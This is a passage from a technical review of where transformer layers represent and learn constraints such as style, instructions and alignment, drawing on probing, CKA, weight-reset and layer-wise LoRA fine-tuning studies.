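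However, the contrast between style and emotion also varies by model. Style is spread more evenly than emotion in Gemma, but much less evenly than emotion in the two Qwen3 models. This variation may have more to do with how well steering works than with style. Style is spread most evenly in the three models where steering it was least successful, and across all six models the rank correlation between best success rate and evenness is −0.94. If a vector hardly works anywhere, its few successes may fall at almost any layer. This could partly explain the wide scatter in Gemma, although the researchers located the best layers with a different measure, the similarity in meaning between the answer and the concept.

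"Style" here also refers to the style of an image, not of the model's writing. The prompts asked the models to describe an image's style, and steering with a Picasso vector counted as a success if the answer mentioned Picasso or his manner of painting. A model can do that in neutral prose, so these results are closer to evidence about topics than about tone.

### One pattern or several?

The term "style" almost certainly covers several patterns across layers. The best evidence comes from comparisons that keep the model and method the same. GPT-2 Small represents the tone of a single word at layer 1 and the tone of a negated phrase a few layers later, along the same direction. In SD-XL, a request for an artist's style takes effect 30 layers after a request for an object, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 shows no such gap.

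A result for one kind of style is therefore weak evidence about another. Even if sentiment is most general in Pythia's middle layers, formality might be readable in much earlier layers when a greeting or a contraction reveals it, or in much later ones when it depends on sentence structure. A proper comparison would test every layer of one model on texts that vary independently in formality and sentiment, with matched vocabulary. The words with two senses from Kialy and colleagues would be a good starting point, because slang can be either praise or insult.

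## How training spreads constraints over the layers

Most of the measurements so far come from finished networks. To see how training spreads constraints over the layers, researchers can train networks of different depths and compare what the networks can do. They can also save copies of a single network during training and measure each copy.

### How many layers does an instruction need?

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, trained small language models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written with a young child's vocabulary. In one version of the dataset, instructions come before each story. They may list words to include, give a sentence that has to appear, ask for features such as dialogue or a bad ending, or summarise the plot. GPT-4 graded the models' new stories out of 10 for following the instructions and for a coherent plot. These are the scores for models with 768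 numbers in the residual stream:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 5.81 | 7.97 | 8.44 | 8.36 | 8.23 |
| Plot | 6.44 | 7.34 | 7.52 | 7.34 | 7.47 |

The second layer helped most, and more than four made no clear difference. (All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the deeper ones may have needed longer.)

Eldan and Li conclude that following instructions depends more on depth, and plot more on width. Widening a two-layer model from 128 numbers to 768 raised the instruction score by 2.74 and the plot score by 2.45. At width 768, adding the second layer raised the instruction score by 79 per cent as much as that widening did, but the plot score by only 37 per cent as much, which supports their conclusion.

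Copying a required sentence, one of the four instructions, is a concrete case where a model needs a second layer. The model has to find, in the instruction, the word it has just written, and then write the word that follows. Elhage and colleagues described how two layers of attention can do this. A head in the first layer records, at each position, which token came before it. A head in the second layer then finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. With only one layer, the records don't exist yet when the search takes place.

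Including a required word seems easier, since a single attention layer could attend to the list and raise the score of every word on it. The grades combine all four kinds of instruction, so they don't show that including a word takes two layers. This early result from very small models is better evidence about instructions in general than about any one constraint.

### Following a depth profile through training

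To watch a constraint develop in one network, a researcher can save copies of it, or *checkpoints*, before and during training, and probe every layer of each one with the same labelled texts. The accuracies form a grid of layers by training steps, which shows the depth profile at each checkpoint and the learning curve of each layer. Each checkpoint needs new probes because training can move a property to a different direction in the stream. If an old probe still works on a later checkpoint, that is evidence that the direction has not changed. The untrained copy shows which properties are already readable with random weights, as sentence length was in BERT. Griffiths and Musolesi used this method to probe for semantic roles in four small models.

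### Do lower layers settle first?

One can also compare checkpoints without choosing a property to look for. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures whether texts with similar vectors in one set of activations also have similar vectors in another. It equals 1 when the two patterns of similarity match. Comparing each layer at successive checkpoints with the same layer at the end of training shows when that layer settles.

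Raghu and colleagues reported in 2017 that early layers settle before later ones in two image classifiers. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) compares how layers converge in models of different sizes. According to *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), it found the same pattern in the Pythia language models using CKA, a related measure. *ITDA*'s own measure shows a weaker version of the pattern. Only the first two layers became stable, and they did so in the last third of training.

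Some of this order arises because a layer's activations depend on its own weights and those of every layer below it, so they usually can't settle until all of those weights have. If the weights of four successive layers stop changing after 10,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 30,000 steps, their activations settle after 10,000, 40,000, 40,000 and 40,000 steps, even though the third and fourth layers finished learning before the second. The order in which activations settle is therefore poor evidence of the order in which layers learn.

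### A language with a known structure

Nobody knows exactly what structure a network has to find in ordinary text, so *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses an artificial language. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which expands into two or three others. Each of those expands in the same way, and a third round produces the sentence's 8 to 27 tokens. Every level has eight possible symbols. The hidden symbols are like the phrases in a real sentence. The network has to predict the last token from all the others.

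The difficulty is that the network doesn't know where the groups begin and end. If *a b c* is a legal group of three, there is a one-in-four chance that *b c* is also a legal group of two. A network that looks only at the last few tokens can't tell which of the two it is completing. Parley calculates the best loss that such a network can reach:

loss ≈ ln(vf) + (1 − f) × ln 2

Here v is the number of symbols (8) and f is the chance that a random group is legal (1/4). The result is 1.21, equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. If the network can detect that the last group has three members, the second term disappears and the choice narrows to two tokens.

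Parley trained networks with the same general design as GPT-2 and tested them on sentences made only of groups of three, which account for about one in 8,000 of the training sentences. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus close to the calculated values. Parley then trained linear probes on every layer at four checkpoints, one from each stage:

| Training step | What the network could use |
| --- | --- |
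| 1,024 | the last few tokens |
| 16,384 | the same, plus the identity of the group before the last |
| 262,144 | two levels of the hidden structure |
| 2,097,152 | all three levels |

Each hidden symbol became readable at the stage that required it. The most abstract symbol Parley probed, which summarises the first nine tokens, was readable from about the middle layer onwards in networks with 6 and 12 layers.

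Parley also probed for the missing token itself, at the last position. Early in training, the prediction stopped improving after a few layers. Later in training, it kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley interprets this to mean that the first half builds up the structure of the sentence and the second half uses it to correct local guesses.

Some of this gradual rise could come from the network copying the hidden symbols from earlier tokens, because they were readable at the 9th, 21st and 24th tokens and the network makes its prediction at the 26th.

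Three-layer networks never reached the final stage, even with more width and about ten million training steps, and Parley conjectures that four layers is the minimum. Six layers trained better, but the learning curves for 6 and 12 layers were practically identical. So the 12-layer network spread a task that 6 layers can handle over all 12, although it was also narrower. A smooth profile over many layers therefore doesn't mean that the task needs that many.

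The profile also depended on the training data. When every training sentence had the same shape, a three-layer network was enough, and it added one level of structure per layer. The pattern with the deepest structure in the middle appeared only when the shapes varied.

Language models trained on real text also change across their layers during training. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), many pairs of layers were similar at early checkpoints, and the layers later separated into distinct blocks. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) tracked the depth at which changes to a concept's representation affect the output. Between the first and last of eight checkpoints, the average depth of this effect moved to later layers in six of seven models by one method and in all seven by another. Like the centre of gravity in probing, this average could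 also have moved because the early layers' effect shrank.

### Where the weights change

Comparing the weights before and after training is a more direct way to look for learning. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) uses a similar idea and tunes only the layers with the largest gradients, on the grounds that these receive the largest and most useful updates.

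But the effect of changing a weight also depends on the weight's input. Suppose training changes one weight in layer 14 by 0.1 and one in layer 30 by 1. If the first weight's input is usually around 20, the layer's output usually changes by about 2. If the second weight's input is nearly always zero, the change almost never affects the output, even though it is ten times as large.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset layers one at a time to their initial weights. Resetting some layers did no harm, but resetting others reduced the network to chance. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarises their results as showing that the later layers of common image classifiers had often changed a lot during training but could still be reset without loss. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization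 of deep networks* (2019) likewise found that how far a layer's weights had moved did not distinguish the critical layers from the others. Resetting is a form of ablation, so here too a layer would look unnecessary if other parts of the network could compensate for its loss.

### Instruction tuning

The same mismatch appears when developers teach a finished language model to follow instructions. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, before and after this training. In the largest model, the CKA between activations before and after training stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. In a separate training run on the 13-billion-parameter model, weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

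These measurements may overstate how much the model learned to follow instructions in its final layers, because activations in the last layer include the effects of every change below it. The weight measurements also cover only attention, but Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* that tuning only the MLP blocks of Llama 2 7B worked almost as well as tuning everything, while tuning only attention worked less well.

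Zhao and colleagues then tried training only some of the layers. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

new W = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. The researchers divided each model into five equal segments, put the additions in some segments only, and compared the results with ordinary LoRA in every layer. These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

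| Model | All layers | Best choice of segments | Position of the best segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | 20–40% of the way up |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | 20–80% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | 20–60% |

Tuning only the last segment did badly. In the smallest model, it scored 13.5 per cent, against 19 per cent for all layers.

So the layers that change most are not the most useful ones to train. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when every layer is trained, the final ones may move furthest because they are closest to the error signal. But few later layers can build on a change there, whereas a small change in the middle can alter what all the later layers do.

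The 7-billion-parameter model's gain of 9.5 points is large. The other two gains are only 3 points each, and the researchers picked the best of several combinations. If they used all 1,319 test problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain much of the smaller gains.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect of this training is "architecturally localized rather than distributed". But their middle region covers 60 per cent of the network, which is hardly localised in the sense used here. They also swapped groups of layers between the original and tuned 13-billion-parameter models, which is a better test of where the training took effect. On a multiple-choice exam, the swaps changed the score by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to show that any region mattered more than the others.

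A LessWrong post, *alignment may be localized*, reports an experiment that copied activations between the original and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Activations from the tuned model's middle layers moved the original most strongly towards answers people prefer. The test used 80 pairs of answers and one small model.

### Is the middle always the best place to train?

Other experiments agree that the last layers are a poor place to train, but not that the middle is best. In *DiaBlo* (2025), tuning a quarter of Llama 3 8B at a time gave these scores on the same maths problems:

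| Layers tuned | 0–7 | 8–15 | 16–23 | 24–31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 60.7% | 58.9% | 40.5% | 31.6% |

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences between answers. Tuning only the bottom layer gave a 14.9 per cent win rate on a chat benchmark, compared with 4.0 per cent for tuning only the top layer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the same figures, so it isn't independent confirmation. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that safety training balanced safety and reasoning better when applied to the middle layers of a 48-layer model than to early or late ones.

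In the second of these studies, changing the bottom layer probably redirects abilities that the other 31 layers already have, so the result doesn't show that a preference for helpful answers is stored in the bottom layer. Tuning a few layers tests where a change can produce a behaviour, much as editing tests where a change can alter a fact, and changes in several places may work.

Shi, Lu and colleagues instead tuned all the layers and then learned which changes the model didn't need. They considered each weight matrix separately and marked the most important 75 per cent. The sets from different training datasets had an overlap of about 0.90 (the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 0.60 for random sets of this size. Between two different models, the overlap was 0.70, so which matrices matter most seems to depend more on the model than on the data.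 Freezing the least important matrices raised Llama 2 7B's conversation score from 3.98 to 4.15 out of 10. Freezing the first layers lowered it to 3.71, while freezing the last layers left it almost unchanged at 3.99.

### Training for tone or for content

None of these language-model experiments compares training for tone with training for content. The closest is *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), which separates the format of an answer from the reasoning behind it. It tuned Ouro-1.4B, a model that sends text through the same stack of layers four times. With a LoRA at layer 20, active only in the last pass, the model learned the answer format but hardly got further in the task (2.6 lines, against 2.5 without tuning). With one at layer 6, it reached 21.6 lines. Tuning a late layer was enough to teach the format here, but a fixed answer format is much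 simpler than a tone.

For images, researchers do train content and style in separate layers. *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* found two blocks of SD-XL that can separate them, although *UnZipLoRA* (2024) judged that split too coarse and used more blocks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitFlux*, studied Flux, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. They first gave some of its 57 blocks a different prompt from the others and checked which prompt the image followed:

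| Blocks given the second prompt | Image follows it for content | Image follows it for style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |

The split is very clean, but "style" in this test meant an object's colour, which is much narrower than Van Gogh's way of painting. The boundary was less sharp when they trained LoRAs on real pictures. Adding the LoRAs from blocks 30 to 32 preserved the subject better but also brought in more of the style. They assigned content to the earlier blocks and style to the later ones in advance, so their success doesn't show that the earlier blocks couldn't have learned a style.

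A fair test for text would tune one fifth of a language model's layers at a time on two sets of answers to the same requests. Every answer would be formal in one set and include an assigned word in the other. Comparing compliance for each fifth would show where the model can learn each constraint. Finding out where ordinary training puts the constraints would require tuning all the layers and then resetting them one at a time.
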